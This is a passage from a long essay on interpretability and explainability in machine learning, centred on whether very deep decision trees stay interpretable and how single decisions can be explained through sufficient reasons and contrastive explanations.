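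Erasmus and colleagues give the example of an 18-layer network that grades the density of breast tissue in X-ray images. To explain why it classified one image as dense, one could list the numbers that represent the image, every weight and connection in the network, and the rule that the network chooses the most probable class. The classification follows from these by deduction. Hardly anybody could understand this explanation, but Erasmus and colleagues still count it as one, because making a deduction longer does not make it invalid. Complexity reduces understanding, which depends on the person as well as the explanation.

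Erasmus and colleagues use "interpret" to mean turning one explanation into another that is easier to understand. One way to do this is to cover fewer cases. Suppose a network has learned to return the absolute value of any number, so that both −3 and 3 give 3. Someone who cares only about positive inputs can replace this rule with "the output equals the input", which is simpler and exactly right for those inputs. Another way is to approximate, as LIME does with its weighted sum. Erasmus and colleagues would count that sum as an interpretation of an explanation that already exists, namely the full calculation.

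On this account, the size of a tree doesn't affect how well it explains a refusal. The complete tree and an applicant's details together imply the refusal, whether the tree has four leaves or a million. But the larger tree's explanation is harder for a person to take in.

Beisbart and Räz find the distinction "rather stipulative". Computer scientists work hard to make models explainable, which would be odd if every model already were, and they start with a model they do not understand, seldom with an explanation that needs interpreting. Beisbart and Räz prefer to treat "interpretable" and "explainable" as synonyms and define both in terms of understanding. They are probably right about ordinary usage, since few people would accept a list of several million weights as an explanation of a diagnosis. But Erasmus and colleagues are right that being able to derive an answer is different from being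 able to understand it, whichever terms we use.

### Interpretability as a field of research

Since about 2020, "interpretability" has also been the name of a research field that tries to reverse-engineer neural networks. Researchers look for the parts of a trained network that produce a given behaviour and work out what each part does. The field's full name is mechanistic interpretability, but people often drop "mechanistic".

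Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, define mechanistic interpretability as the practice of producing explanations of neural networks that are "Model-level, Ontic, Causal-Mechanistic, and Falsifiable". Roughly, the explanations must be about the network itself, refer to things that really exist inside it, trace causes to their effects, and be refutable by experiment. Ayonrinde and Jaburi hold that networks contain implicit explanations, which researchers can extract and understand.

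Interpretability in this sense is a kind of research, done mostly on models that are not interpretable in Rudin's sense. Like post-hoc explanation, it starts after training, but its standard is stricter, because an explanation must describe how the model actually reaches its answers. The weighted sum for the loan tree gives the right answer in every case but would still fail, because the tree does not add anything up.

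### Official definitions

Official documents have not settled the vocabulary. In the AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide for organisations published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in January 2023, explainability refers to a representation of the mechanisms by which a system operates, and interpretability to the meaning of its output in the context of its intended purpose. The framework also links transparency with what happened, explainability with how the system reached a decision, and interpretability with why. An earlier NIST report on the psychology of the two concepts also connects interpretation with meaning in context, and concludes that developers should tailor a system's output to different types of users.

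NIST's usage nearly reverses Rudin's. A printout of the loan tree shows the mechanism, so it would count as explainability under NIST's framework, whereas Rudin would call the tree interpretable and say that it needs no explanation. A note telling the applicant that a refusal reflects the bank's estimate of the risk, not a judgement of their character, would help with interpretability in NIST's sense without revealing anything about the tree.

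Article 13 of the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires high-risk systems to be "sufficiently transparent to enable deployers to interpret a system's output" and use it appropriately. The Act counts most systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk. A deployer is an organisation that uses the system, so in the loan example Article 13 protects the bank, not the applicant. It also concerns interpreting the output, not the model. A bank that knows what a score means, how often it is wrong and when to disregard it could arguably satisfy this wording with a model that nobody can read. Applicants would have to rely on Article 86, which gives people affected by certain decisions a right to a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Rudin complained that the EU's earlier data-protection law left it unclear whether an explanation had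 to be accurate, complete or faithful to the model, and the same complaint could be made about "clear and meaningful".

ISO/IEC 22989 (2022), the international standard on AI terminology, defines explainability as an AI system's ability to express the important factors behind its results in a way that humans can understand. This definition is closer to that of Barredo Arrieta and colleagues than to NIST's, because a list of important factors need not represent the system's mechanism.

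### The usages compared

The last column of this table applies each usage to the same case, a neural network that nobody can follow but that comes with a helpful post-hoc explanation.

| Usage | What is interpretable | What explanation or explainability is | Is the network interpretable? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Doshi-Velez and Kim | A system, to a human | Part of the definition of interpretability | Yes |
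| Lipton | A model, through transparency or post-hoc explanation | One form of interpretability | Only in the post-hoc sense |
| Rudin | A model with a suitably restricted form | A second model that imitates a black box | No |
| Barredo Arrieta and colleagues | A model that makes sense as it stands | Details and reasons that a model gives to an audience | No, but it is explainable |
| Erasmus and colleagues | An explanation | A derivation, causal account or mechanism, understood or not | Yes, if the new account makes the full calculation easier to understand |
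| Fleisher | A model that the people concerned can understand | A separate output that lets them understand a decision | No, but it is explainable |
| Beisbart and Räz | A model and its behaviour | The same as interpretability | To the extent that people understand it |
| NIST's framework | A system's output | A representation of the system's mechanisms | Yes, if users learn what the output means |
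| Ayonrinde and Jaburi | Not a property; the name of a practice | A causal account of the network's insides | The question does not arise |

### Four words and three cases

For very deep trees, the most useful vocabulary has separate terms for properties that can occur without one another. A model is interpretable if a given person can understand it in reasonable time. This is a matter of degree, and an auditor may understand a model that an applicant cannot. A model is explainable if someone can give reasons for its outputs, either from the model itself or by a separate method. "Transparent" still means open to inspection step by step, and "disclosure" still means making something available to outsiders. Calling a model explainable in this sense does not guarantee that the reasons are correct, so one always has to ask how they relate to what the model did.

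A model can be interpretable but undisclosed. For example, a lender might have a secret scorecard of seven lines, each of which adds or subtracts a few points for something like a missed payment, and give a loan to anyone with 5 points or more. The staff can learn the card in a minute, and applicants could too if the lender let them see it. Rudin thinks COMPAS is much the same, since its documentation suggests that it would be interpretable if its owner published it. She still calls it a black box, because she uses that term both for models that are too complicated to understand and for models that are secret. Publishing the scorecard would completely fix the problem, but publishing a model that is too complicated would not.

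A different lender uses such a network, along with a language model that writes a letter to each refused applicant and was trained on explanations that earlier applicants found convincing. Lipton describes a similar system that explained a game-playing program's decisions by producing the sort of explanation human players had given, and warns that such explanations may be plausible without being faithful to the program's decisions. The lender's network is explainable, since every applicant gets reasons, but it is not interpretable, and the reasons may be false. The lender can test them. If a letter gives a short employment history as the reason for refusal, the lender can lengthen the history in the applicant's record and run the network again. If the answer changes, the employment history mattered, though the letter may still have left out other reasons. Applicants cannot run this test,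 and a well-written letter gives them no reason to ask for it.

Finally, suppose a bank publishes a full decision tree of depth 20 that uses only plainly worded tests. The bank has disclosed the model, and the model is transparent because anyone can check what happens at every step. It is also explainable. An applicant's path of 20 tests records exactly what the tree did, so Rudin's complaint about unfaithful explanations does not apply. She also notes that a logical model can be large while each of its explanations is small. But the tree has more than a million leaves. A person who looked at one leaf every second without stopping would need 12 days to see them all, and would forget nearly all of them. An applicant can learn why the bank refused a loan, but nobody can learn the bank's lending policy by reading the tree.

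## The argument that very deep trees stop being interpretable

People have complained about unreadable decision trees for about forty years. In *Simplifying Decision Trees*, Quinlan (1986) found that the programs of the time grew trees that were accurate and efficient but often too complex for experts to understand. He doubted whether such "opaque structures" counted as knowledge, however well they worked. The paper, published in a journal under the same title in 1987, compares four ways of simplifying a tree without making it less accurate.

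Quinlan later borrowed an extreme example from the AI researcher Donald Michie, in a passage that Gaines quotes in *Transforming Rules and Trees into Comprehensible Knowledge Structures*. ID3 had grown a tree for a chess endgame from a complete set of positions. The tree was entirely correct, but chess experts could not understand any of it. Michie described their experience as "just a total blackout". The experts knew the game and the data included every position, so neither ignorance nor overfitting can explain this. Bohanec and Bratko studied the same kind of case, in which a tree represents its subject correctly and its only fault is its size. By 1997, Breslow and Aha could write in their survey, *Simplifying decision trees*, that users cannot comprehend the trees produced for many practical tasks.

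Lipton generalised the point. In *The Myth of Model Interpretability*, a KDnuggets blog post that preceded his paper, he wrote only that a single tree might stop being interpretable if it grew too large. In the paper, he denies that linear models, rule-based systems or decision trees are intrinsically interpretable, and adds that very large examples of each, including deep decision trees, "could all be considered less transparent than comparatively compact neural networks". This comparison needs a separate argument, because a tree could be too large for anyone to understand and still be clearer than any network.

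### The argument step by step

Lipton gives his reasoning in a few lines. Written out in full, it is roughly this:

1. A model is interpretable to a person only if that person can grasp the model in reasonable time.
2. There is a limit to what anyone can grasp in reasonable time.
3. Whatever the limit is, some decision trees exceed it.
4. Therefore some decision trees are not interpretable, and a model is not interpretable just because it is a decision tree.

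This modest conclusion does not specify which trees are too large, and it would be equally true of linear models with a million weights.

The full tree of depth 20, which has 1,048,576 leaves, illustrates what exceeding the limit could mean. In five seconds, a person can read a leaf's answer and perhaps the last one or two tests above it. At that rate, reading every leaf would take 5,242,880 seconds, which is about 61 days without sleep or 182 eight-hour working days. The reader would also have to remember the leaves and notice which ones belong together.

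Räz explains why size makes trees in particular hard to interpret. A linear model responds to a given change in a feature in the same way everywhere, so it is enough to know its response at one point. Knowing how a tree behaves in one region doesn't help predict how it behaves in another, so each leaf may have to be learned separately. For example, someone who learns that the loan tree refuses every applicant with a past default still knows nothing about how it treats incomes.

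### Functions that nobody could grasp

Räz also has an argument that does not depend on reading speed. It concerns what he calls functional interpretability, the degree to which people understand the function a trained model computes. This understanding is global and largely leaves aside the model's inner workings. People grasp a function to the extent that they can, for instance, tell how its output changes when an input changes, or anticipate its general behaviour without calculating. Räz requires a grasp that people can teach to one another and check, so a feeling of understanding is not enough.

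A tree of unlimited size can fit any finite dataset, so it can match an arbitrarily complex function at any finite number of points. Räz argues that nobody can grasp such a function or the trees that match it. He concludes that trees are interpretable only if their size is limited.

The argument as it stands is incomplete, because a tree can agree with an incomprehensible function at a few points and still be comprehensible. On any four applicants, the loan tree agrees with countless functions that nobody could understand, yet the tree itself is easy to understand. Räz needs cases with many points, where the answers follow no pattern that a person could use instead of the tree.

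Suppose a bank records ten yes-or-no features, giving 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible kinds of applicant. A full tree of depth 10 can give each kind its own leaf, so it can compute any function of the ten features, as *Spectral Norm of Symmetric Functions* (2012) observes. Each leaf can be labelled "grant" or "refuse", so there are 2¹⁰²⁴ possible lending policies. But there are fewer than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ descriptions shorter than 1,000 binary digits, which is about 125 characters of ordinary text. So fewer than one policy in 2²⁴ (about 17 million) has a description that short, whatever language the bank uses. Most policies have no description much shorter than a list of all 1,024 answers.

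So Räz is right about decision trees as a class. But the calculation doesn't show that a tree grown from real lending records is like this, because real lending policies are not picked at random.

### Depth and size

"Very deep" poorly describes the trees that are hard to interpret. This table compares a full tree with a one-sided tree of the same depth, again at five seconds a leaf.

| Depth | Full tree | One-sided tree |
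| --- | --- | --- |
| 6 | 5 minutes | 35 seconds |
| 10 | 85 minutes | 55 seconds |
| 15 | 46 hours | 80 seconds |
| 20 | 61 days | 105 seconds |

A bank clerk could learn the 20 rules of a one-sided tree of depth 20 in an afternoon. A one-sided tree about 1,000 tests deep takes as long to read as a full tree of depth 10. Deep enough one-sided trees do become unmanageable, which is why Lipton includes "unwieldy rule lists" among his examples.

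Developers who want readable trees often limit the depth, because a shallow tree is always small. *Empowering Decision Trees via Shape Function Branching* (2025), which proposes trees whose tests can divide a feature's range at several points, argues that a tree stays interpretable only if its maximum depth is small enough, and uses a maximum of six. With two branches at each test, such a tree can have at most 63 tests and 64 leaves. But the limit also excludes some small trees, such as a one-sided tree of depth 7, which has only eight leaves.

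The argument should therefore be about size rather than depth. It still holds, since the number of leaves has no upper limit either, but it does not apply to a tree just because one path is long.

### Where to draw the line

Nobody has found a size at which trees suddenly stop making sense. The limits researchers use are partly conventional and do not all concern the same thing. *Improving the Validity of Decision Trees as Explanations* (2023) compared CART trees with a maximum depth of 4 to trees allowed a depth of up to 20. The deeper trees gave explanations well above five to nine items, which the paper, following earlier work, treats as the limit of human understanding. This limit applies to the explanation of a single decision. A full tree of depth 6 is within this limit because each path has six tests, but anyone who wants to understand the whole tree has to follow 64 leaves.

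Räz treats interpretability as a matter of degree. This avoids the objection someone might raise that if adding one leaf never turns an interpretable tree into an uninterpretable one, then trees never become uninterpretable. The same reasoning would show that adding grains of sand one at a time never produces a heap. If interpretability were all or nothing, Räz would have to say exactly how small a "small" tree is.

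Räz has another reason for preferring degrees to a cut-off. A cut-off would require a single score for interpretability, and he doubts that there is one, because interpretability depends on several things that do not vary together. These include the number of inputs, the size of the model, and how much one feature's effect depends on other features. Even the loan tree is complicated by the last standard, since a guarantor matters only for applicants with an income under 20,000 and no past default. But it is still easy to understand because it has only four leaves.

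On the graded view, trees become less and less interpretable as they get larger, with no point at which they stop being interpretable. People can disagree about a tree with 100 leaves while agreeing about one with a million.

However, lawyers spend far more than 61 days learning a tax code, and some come to understand it well. Its principles and recurring ideas help them predict the rules in parts they haven't read. Whether anyone could understand a million-leaf tree in the same way depends on whether its leaves follow a pattern.

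### A large tree with a simple rule

Parity is a standard example in computer science of a simple rule that needs a large tree. The parity of a string of bits (0s and 1s) is 1 if it has an odd number of 1s, and 0 otherwise. Anyone who can count the 1s can apply this rule to ten bits.

A decision tree that tests one bit at a time needs 1,024 leaves to do the same. If one of its paths reached a leaf without testing the seventh bit, two strings that differ only in that bit could end at the same leaf and get the same answer, although one has an odd number of 1s and the other an even number. Every path must therefore test all ten bits, so the tree is full. Rewriting it as rules does not help much. *Separating Circuits* (Xu, 2021) describes the usual method, which turns each path that ends in a 1 into a list of conditions joined by "and". This gives 512 rules of ten conditions each.

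A neural network can be much smaller. Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams trained networks on parity problems with two to eight bits in the 1980s, and found that the networks had learned to count. These networks have one layer of "hidden" units between the input and the output. In the idealised version for ten bits, there are ten hidden units:

- The first switches on if at least one bit is 1, the second if at least two are, and so on up to ten.
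- The output unit adds up the hidden units with alternating weights of +1 and −1.

If seven bits are 1, the first seven hidden units are on, and the sum is 1 − 1 + 1 − 1 + 1 − 1 + 1 = 1. If an eighth bit is also 1, the eighth hidden unit subtracts 1 and the sum is 0. The sum equals the parity: 1 when the number of 1s is odd and 0 when it is even.

| Form of the rule | 10 bits | 20 bits |
| --- | --- | --- |
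| English | One sentence | The same sentence |
| Threshold network | 10 hidden units, 121 weights and thresholds | 20 hidden units, 441 weights and thresholds |
| Decision tree | 1,023 tests, 1,024 leaves | 1,048,575 tests, 1,048,576 leaves |

Lipton's comparison is therefore correct for at least one function. The network is compact and one can explain what every unit does, while the tree for 20 bits takes 61 days to read. Rumelhart and colleagues report that they had not thought of this solution before they found it in their trained networks. They learned it by reading a neural network, whereas Michie's chess experts could not learn anything by reading their tree.

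A more ordinary lending rule than parity causes a similar problem. Suppose a bank carries out ten checks and grants a loan to anyone who passes at least five. A tree can stop testing an applicant as soon as they have passed five checks or failed six, but it still needs 462 leaves, one for each sequence of passes and failures that leads to a decision. A customer would understand the policy immediately if the bank stated it in words, but would probably never work it out from a drawing of the tree.

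Both examples show that a tree's size measures how a function is represented, and that the function itself may be much simpler. But the argument assumes that a tree too large to read must compute something too complicated to understand. The parity tree is too large to read by any reasonable standard, yet a child could learn what it computes.

Räz's account can accommodate this, though it makes "interpretable tree" a slightly awkward phrase. Functional interpretability is about the function, but he holds that people grasp a function through some representation of it, which for a tree is the drawing of its branches. Someone who has both the parity tree and the sentence understands the function very well, but none of that understanding comes from the tree. Without the sentence, they would have to work it out from the tree. They might notice that the two branches below any test always give opposite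 answers, but they would need software to confirm this at more than a thousand tests.

Gaines gives a less artificial example. He expresses the solution to a small contact lens prescription problem, with 24 possible cases, in several equivalent forms. ID3's tree uses 23 conditions and conclusions, while a set of rules with exceptions, in which branches may rejoin, uses only 11. The tree is larger partly because an ordinary tree has to repeat the same group of tests on each route that leads to the same situation.

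Perhaps Michie's chess tree was unreadable for a similar reason. Shapiro's thesis on learning rules from examples also found that earlier programs had produced rules opaque to their users. Using a more structured method and examples supplied by experts, he obtained correct and understandable rules for classifying chess endgame positions. This suggests that the form of the earlier rules was at least part of the problem, though it doesn't prove that every endgame has an understandable solution.

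So a tree's size alone doesn't show whether its function is beyond human understanding. But a large tree doesn't necessarily have a simple rule behind it. As Lipton points out in his blog post, people often turn to machine learning because simple, easily understood rules are not good enough for the problem. The calculation about lending policies also shows that very few functions have short descriptions. A tree grown from lending records is probably harder to describe than parity but easier than a random list of answers. If nobody has found a shorter description of the tree, it is for practical purposes as hard to understand as its size suggests.

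### The case for trees of any size

Defenders of decision trees can accept all of this and still reject the argument's premise that interpretability requires understanding the whole model. Most people affected by a model want to know about one decision. For them, a large tree is hardly worse than a small one. Even in the full tree of depth 20, an applicant needs to read only 20 tests, which takes less than two minutes at five seconds each.

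Each of those tests also stays as readable as it was in the smallest tree. "Income under 20,000" means the same at the eighteenth test as at the second. Its role depends on its position, but Gaines points out that a reader can work out any node's role from the path above it and the nodes directly below it. The rest of the tree, however large, is irrelevant. A reader can also take out a branch, such as the part for applicants with a past default, and study it as a complete tree for those applicants.

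Neural networks of a useful size offer nothing similar. A modest network with 50 inputs, two hidden layers of 100 units each and one output has 15,100 connections. A person doing one multiplication a second would need more than four hours to check a single answer, and would still not know why the applicant was refused. They also could not isolate the part of the network that deals with past defaults, since nearly every unit may contribute to every answer.

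Results in theoretical computer science support this contrast. Suppose an applicant asks whether some of their details settle the decision, whatever the others are. In the loan tree, an applicant with a guarantor and no past default gets the loan at any income, so those two details settle it. A computer can check this in any tree by following every branch consistent with the known details and comparing the decisions at the leaves it reaches. It visits each node at most once, so the check is fast even on a tree with a million leaves. For neural networks, the same check is coNP-complete, as *Local vs. Global Interpretability* (2024) notes, which means no known method is fast on every network.

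*Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (2020) proves that, under standard assumptions, several such questions are strictly easier to answer for a class of tree-like models than for neural networks. It presents the result as agreeing with the common belief that trees are more interpretable, but does not claim to have found the right definition of interpretability.

This is a strong case for preferring a large tree to a large network, but a less convincing one for calling the large tree interpretable without qualification. The complexity results are about computers, which can visit a million nodes in a moment, while people need 61 days. Being able to read single tests also helps less than it seems to with questions about the whole policy. If a bank's full tree of depth 20 uses 50 features, each feature appears in about 21,000 tests on average. A regulator who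 wants to know how the bank treats low incomes can read any one of those tests, but has no practical way to combine them by hand. An applicant checking a single decision is much better off, although a list of 20 tests may not be a good explanation.

The argument also has an exception among very simple models. Belle and Papantonis (2020), in *Principles and Practice of Explainable Machine Learning*, accept that a person could work through a neural network with no hidden layers, but consider such networks of very little practical interest. That is too dismissive if one counts logistic regression, a linear model that converts its weighted sum into a probability. A network with no hidden layer and the usual output unit does the same calculation. According to Lipton, the credit-scoring company FICO uses logistic regression for its models and gives interpretability as a reason. Few people would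 call these models neural networks, but they are compact, useful and far easier to grasp as a whole than a tree with a million leaves.

### What a growing tree loses

Barredo Arrieta and colleagues take a position between the two sides, and Belle and Papantonis adopt it almost unchanged. Instead of asking whether a large tree is transparent, they use Lipton's three levels and describe what happens to each of them:

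| The tree | What remains |
| --- | --- |
| Small, with understandable features | A person can simulate it |
| Too large to simulate, with understandable features | It is decomposable: a person can understand each part |
| Too large, with complex relations between features | It is only algorithmically transparent |

This explains why both sides of the dispute sound right. People who call a very deep tree uninterpretable mean that nobody can take in the whole tree, while those who call it interpretable mean that anyone can still read its parts. These claims don't contradict each other, provided each side says whether it means the whole tree or its parts.

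Of the losses in the table, only the first results from a tree's size. A tree that tests plain features remains decomposable at any depth, and becomes less so only if someone gives it complicated features. This can also happen to a small tree, as it did to the loan tree with the scoring firm's anonymous features.

"Algorithmically transparent" also means different things to different authors. Lipton applies it to the training procedure. Belle and Papantonis define it as the ability to understand the procedure the model follows to produce its output, and say that people can understand a tree in this way by moving through it from test to test. By that definition, a tree keeps the last level however large it grows, because the procedure is always to carry out a test and follow the branch. But understanding the procedure is a very weak achievement, since someone can know how to use a telephone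 directory without knowing anyone's number.

Belle and Papantonis themselves warn that transparency does not guarantee that a model is easy to explain. Their summary table lists separate explanation methods as "not needed" for decision trees, but in the text they recommend considering them when a transparent model becomes too complex, and add that one might then consider an opaque model too. The first suggestion is reasonable, since a regulator who cannot read a million leaves may well need a summary. The second is harder to justify on grounds of understanding. A bank that replaced its very deep tree with a neural network might gain accuracy, but it would lose the readable tests and the exact record of each decision, which the tree had kept as it grew.

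## Explaining a single decision of a deep tree

An applicant who wants to know why a full tree of depth 20 led to a refusal has to read only the 20 tests on the path. Depth alone does not make the explanation long, because tests on the same feature may be merged. If the 20 tests involve only three features, such as income, age and debts, they reduce to at most three conditions. Each test on income sets an upper or lower limit, so together they leave a single range, such as 18,000 to 23,500, and the same is true of age and debts. Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva (2022), in *On Tackling Explanation Redundancy in Decision Trees*, merge repeated tests in this way before they analyse a path. If the bank records 50 features, however, a path might test 20 different ones and leave nothing to merge.

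This is a good reason to think that deep trees can explain their decisions, but some conditions on a path may be irrelevant to the decision.

### Tests that make no difference

In the loan tree, 12 applicants follow the path "no past default, income under 20,000, guarantor, therefore grant". An applicant with a guarantor and no past default gets the loan at any income, though someone reading this path might think that a low income helped. The other two conditions matter, because the applicant would fail at test 1 with a past default and at test 3 without a guarantor.

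Another 18 applicants follow the path "no past default, income under 20,000, no guarantor, therefore refuse". The condition "no past default" is needless here, since the bank would also have refused these people if they had defaulted. Income and guarantor both matter, because a change in either would have got them a loan. In total, two of the tree's four paths include a needless condition and the other two include none, so 30 of the 100 applicants follow a path with a needless condition.

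The notion of a sufficient reason makes this precise. Let f be the function that the tree computes, and v the applicant's feature values. A set S of features is a sufficient reason for the decision if

f(x) = f(v) for every case x that has the same values as v on the features in S.

The features on a path always form a sufficient reason. A sufficient reason is irreducible if removing any feature would lose the guarantee, and researchers also call an irreducible reason an abductive explanation. "No past default and a guarantor" and "income under 20,000 and no guarantor" are both irreducible. Izza and colleagues take the conditions from the path rather than from the applicant's exact values, because "income under 20,000" is more informative than "income of 14,300".

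One of their examples comes from a textbook and has exactly the same shape as the loan tree. It predicts whether someone will read or skip a message in an online discussion, from the message's length, whether it starts a new thread, and whether the reader knows its author. The tree predicts "reads" for a short follow-up message from a known author, but the test for a new thread makes no difference to that prediction. Izza and colleagues list 24 trees from textbooks and papers, and each has at least one path with a needless test. The share of such paths ranges from 11% to 80% across the trees. The list is not a random sample, and some trees outside it have no needless tests. In Quinlan's tree for Saturday mornings, for example, every condition on each of the five paths is necessary.

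For some rules, no tree can avoid the problem. Suppose a bank refuses anyone who shows at least one of 20 warning signs, such as a recent bankruptcy or a false address. Whichever sign the tree tests first, applicants who have it get a refusal and their branch ends. For everybody else, the same rule applies to the 19 remaining signs. This repeats until one sign is left, so the tree is one-sided whatever the order of the tests. An applicant whose only warning sign is tested last follows a path of 20 tests, which records that 19 signs are absent and one is present, even though the one present is a sufficient reason for the refusal by itself.

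Izza and colleagues prove that, for any number of features m, every tree that correctly computes "at least one of m features is true" has a path with m tests on which one feature is enough to determine the answer. They assume that the learning algorithm stops testing once the answer is settled. A path can therefore be longer than an irreducible reason by any factor, even in the smallest possible tree.

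The tree for 20 warning signs has only 21 leaves, and the bank's staff could learn its whole rule in seconds, yet one of its paths is a poor explanation. The parity tree is far too large to read, but none of its paths contains a needless test. Needless tests on a path and the size of a tree are therefore separate problems, and a deep tree can have either or both.

### How often it happens

Izza and colleagues measured the problem in trees grown from 67 public datasets with two learning programs. Interpretable AI is designed to produce readable trees, and they limited it to a depth of 6. They ran ITI (Incremental Tree Induction) with pruning, and its trees were deeper on average. They counted a path as redundant if it contained at least one removable feature. On average, 32.1% of the paths in the Interpretable AI trees were redundant, compared with 46.9% in the ITI trees. According to the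 paper, a higher depth limit would in most cases have raised the percentage for Interpretable AI.

Individual trees differ widely from these averages. In Interpretable AI's 22-leaf tree for rating cars, 86% of the paths were redundant, while its 61-leaf tree for recognising handwritten digits had no redundant paths. A likely reason is that the digits tree has ten possible answers, so changing one feature is less likely to leave the answer unchanged.

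On average, the redundant paths covered 20.1% of all possible combinations of feature values for Interpretable AI and 37.7% for ITI. These figures do not measure the share of real cases affected. In the loan tree, for instance, the two redundant paths cover two of the eight possible combinations, or 25%, but 30% of the applicants.

ITI grew a tree of depth 48 from data on thyroid disease. One of its paths had 40 tests, although five or six features were enough to determine the answer. In another tree, with a depth of 60 and 9,969 nodes, nine features were enough for a path of 48 tests. Izza and colleagues say that the unnecessary features can outnumber the necessary ones by more than seven to one, but this overstates the problem because the thyroid data have only 21 features, so at least 19 of the 40 tests repeat a feature already tested on the path. Merging the tests on each feature would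 shorten the path to at most 21 conditions, even before removing unnecessary features.

Algorithms that search for the smallest good tree also produce redundant paths, which made up between 55% and 75% of the paths in the published examples that Izza and colleagues examined. One small tree, with eight leaves, classifies positions in noughts and crosses. One of its paths tests the centre and all four corners, but the tree gives the same answer whenever X holds both right-hand corners. The algorithm searched for an accurate tree with few leaves, which does not guarantee short reasons.

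### Removing needless tests

A computer can find an irreducible reason quickly. The method in Izza and colleagues' paper starts with all the features on the path fixed and tries to free them one at a time, letting each take any value. After freeing a feature, the computer follows every branch consistent with the features still fixed. If it reaches a leaf with a different answer, the feature matters, so the computer fixes it again. Otherwise, the feature stays free.

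For the 12 applicants who got a loan because of a guarantor, the steps are as follows.

| Feature to free | Leaves within reach | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Past default | Refuse at test 1, grant at test 3 | Keep it |
| Income | Grant at test 2, grant at test 3 | Remove it |
| Guarantor (income is already free) | Grant at test 2, grant and refuse at test 3 | Keep it |

This leaves "no past default and a guarantor". For the 18 applicants without a guarantor, the computer first frees the past default. It reaches only refusals, at tests 1 and 3, so it removes that condition. Freeing the income then leads to a grant at test 2, and freeing the guarantor leads to one at test 3, so it keeps both conditions.

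The computer needs only one round, because it never has to recheck a feature it has kept. If freeing the past default changes the answer while the income is fixed, it will also do so once the income is free, because the computer then checks all the same cases and more.

A full tree of depth 20 has 2,097,151 nodes. If the path contains 20 different features, one attempt per feature takes at most 20 × 2,097,151, or about 42 million, node visits, which is little work for a computer. In the experiments, removing the redundancy took an average of 0.06 seconds per tree for Interpretable AI and 0.29 seconds for ITI.

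Comparing the applicant's path with the paths to the opposite answer gives the same result and also shows the applicant how to change the decision. For each leaf with the opposite answer, one lists the features on which the two paths conflict. The 18 refused applicants conflict with the grant at test 2 only on income, and with the grant at test 3 only on the guarantor. A sufficient reason must contain at least one feature from every list, since otherwise the applicant could reach the leaf for a missed list without changing anything in the reason. Here, the reason must include both income and guarantor.

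The lists also show which changes would lead to a different decision. For these applicants, either a higher income or a guarantor would be enough. Researchers call a set of changes a contrastive explanation if it is enough to change the decision and no smaller part of it would be. For any one case, there are at most as many contrastive explanations as the tree has leaves with a different answer, and a computer can find them all quickly. A refused applicant will often find them more useful than a sufficient reason.

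### Several reasons for one decision

The path can also leave out an important reason. Consider an applicant who has a past default, an income under 20,000 and no guarantor. The bank refuses the application at test 1, and "past default" is an irreducible reason. But "income under 20,000 and no guarantor" is also an irreducible reason, since it leads to a refusal with or without a default. Suppose the default was a clerical error. An applicant who knew only the path would expect to get the loan once the bank had corrected the record, but the bank would refuse again at test 3. To get the loan, the applicant needs a clean record and either a higher income or a guarantor.

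Izza and colleagues discuss the same situation in the tree for online messages. They regard only the reason on the path as interesting, because the path does not test the other features. That makes sense for describing what the tree did, but less sense for an applicant who wants to understand their own situation.

Even a single path can contain several irreducible reasons. *On the Explanatory Power of Decision Trees* (Audemard, Bellart and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a small tree that recognises a type of orchid. One plant has fragrant flowers, one or two leaves, large flowers and a sympodial growth habit (each new shoot grows from the base of an older one), and its path tests all four features. Fragrance and growth habit are enough to determine the classification, and so are leaves, flower size and growth habit. The removal method finds one of these reasons, depending on the order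 in which it frees the features. If it frees fragrance first, it ends with the three-feature reason rather than the shorter one.

With more features, the number of reasons can become enormous. For one image of a handwritten digit, Audemard and colleagues count 482,185,073,664 irreducible reasons, some of which have little in common. They conclude that in such cases a single reason is not informative enough and nobody could make sense of the full list. They suggest reporting which features appear in every reason and which appear in at least one. A computer can find both sets quickly for a tree. In the orchid example, growth habit appears in every reason. For the applicant with a past default, a low income and no guarantor, each of the three features appears in at least one reason, but none appears in every reason. The applicant would at least learn from this that the default is not the only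 obstacle.

### Whether a computed explanation makes the tree interpretable

Izza and colleagues argue that if interpretability means having short explanations, trees are not in general interpretable, since their paths are so often longer than necessary. They reject the common defence that trees are interpretable because the path is the explanation and nobody has to compute anything. They believe the real advantage of trees is that computers can work out exact explanations for them efficiently.

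Their argument depends on equating interpretability with short explanations, which is too strict. An extra condition on two of its paths does not make the loan tree hard to understand, because anyone who can see the whole tree can see that the condition is unnecessary. Unnecessary conditions do more harm in a deep tree, where the reader sees only the path and cannot tell which of the 20 tests mattered. Izza and colleagues note that a doctor in this position might focus on the wrong symptoms.

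The path is a correct record of what the tree did, including the tests that turned out not to matter, while the irreducible reason gives conditions that would have led to the same answer whatever the applicant's other details were. The irreducible reason is shorter but harder to check. Suppose a full tree of depth 20 tests one feature per level, with no feature repeated, and an irreducible reason keeps 8 of the 20 features on a path. To confirm by hand that those 8 settle the decision, a person would have to check that all 2¹², or 4,096, leaves consistent with them give the same answer. This would take nearly six hours at five seconds a leaf, whereas the applicant can check the path in two minutes.

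Such an explanation is therefore post-hoc, but it is exact, so Rudin's objection to unfaithful explanations does not apply. The applicant still has to trust the bank's software or ask someone with a copy of the tree to run the method again. The computation seems to make a deep tree more explainable without making it easier to read.

The guarantee behind a sufficient reason may also be stronger than anyone needs, because it covers every combination of feature values, including those that never occur. Suppose that nobody will act as guarantor for a person who has defaulted. Every real applicant with a guarantor then has no past default, so having a guarantor is enough to determine the decision. The method above would still give "no past default and a guarantor" as the reason, because it also considers applicants with both a guarantor and a past default.

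Amir, Bassan and Katz (2024), in *Hard to Explain*, study explanations that consider only realistic cases. A second model must judge which cases are realistic, and it may be far more complicated than the tree. For example, a simple tree can tell images of the digit 0 from images of the digit 1, but recognising whether an image shows a digit at all may take a large neural network. They prove that the difficulty of finding an explanation then depends on the more complicated model, so a task that is easy for the tree alone can become intractable. If a decision tree can also judge which cases are realistic, developers can combine the two trees into one, and explanations remain easy to find.

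### Ranking models by the cost of explaining them

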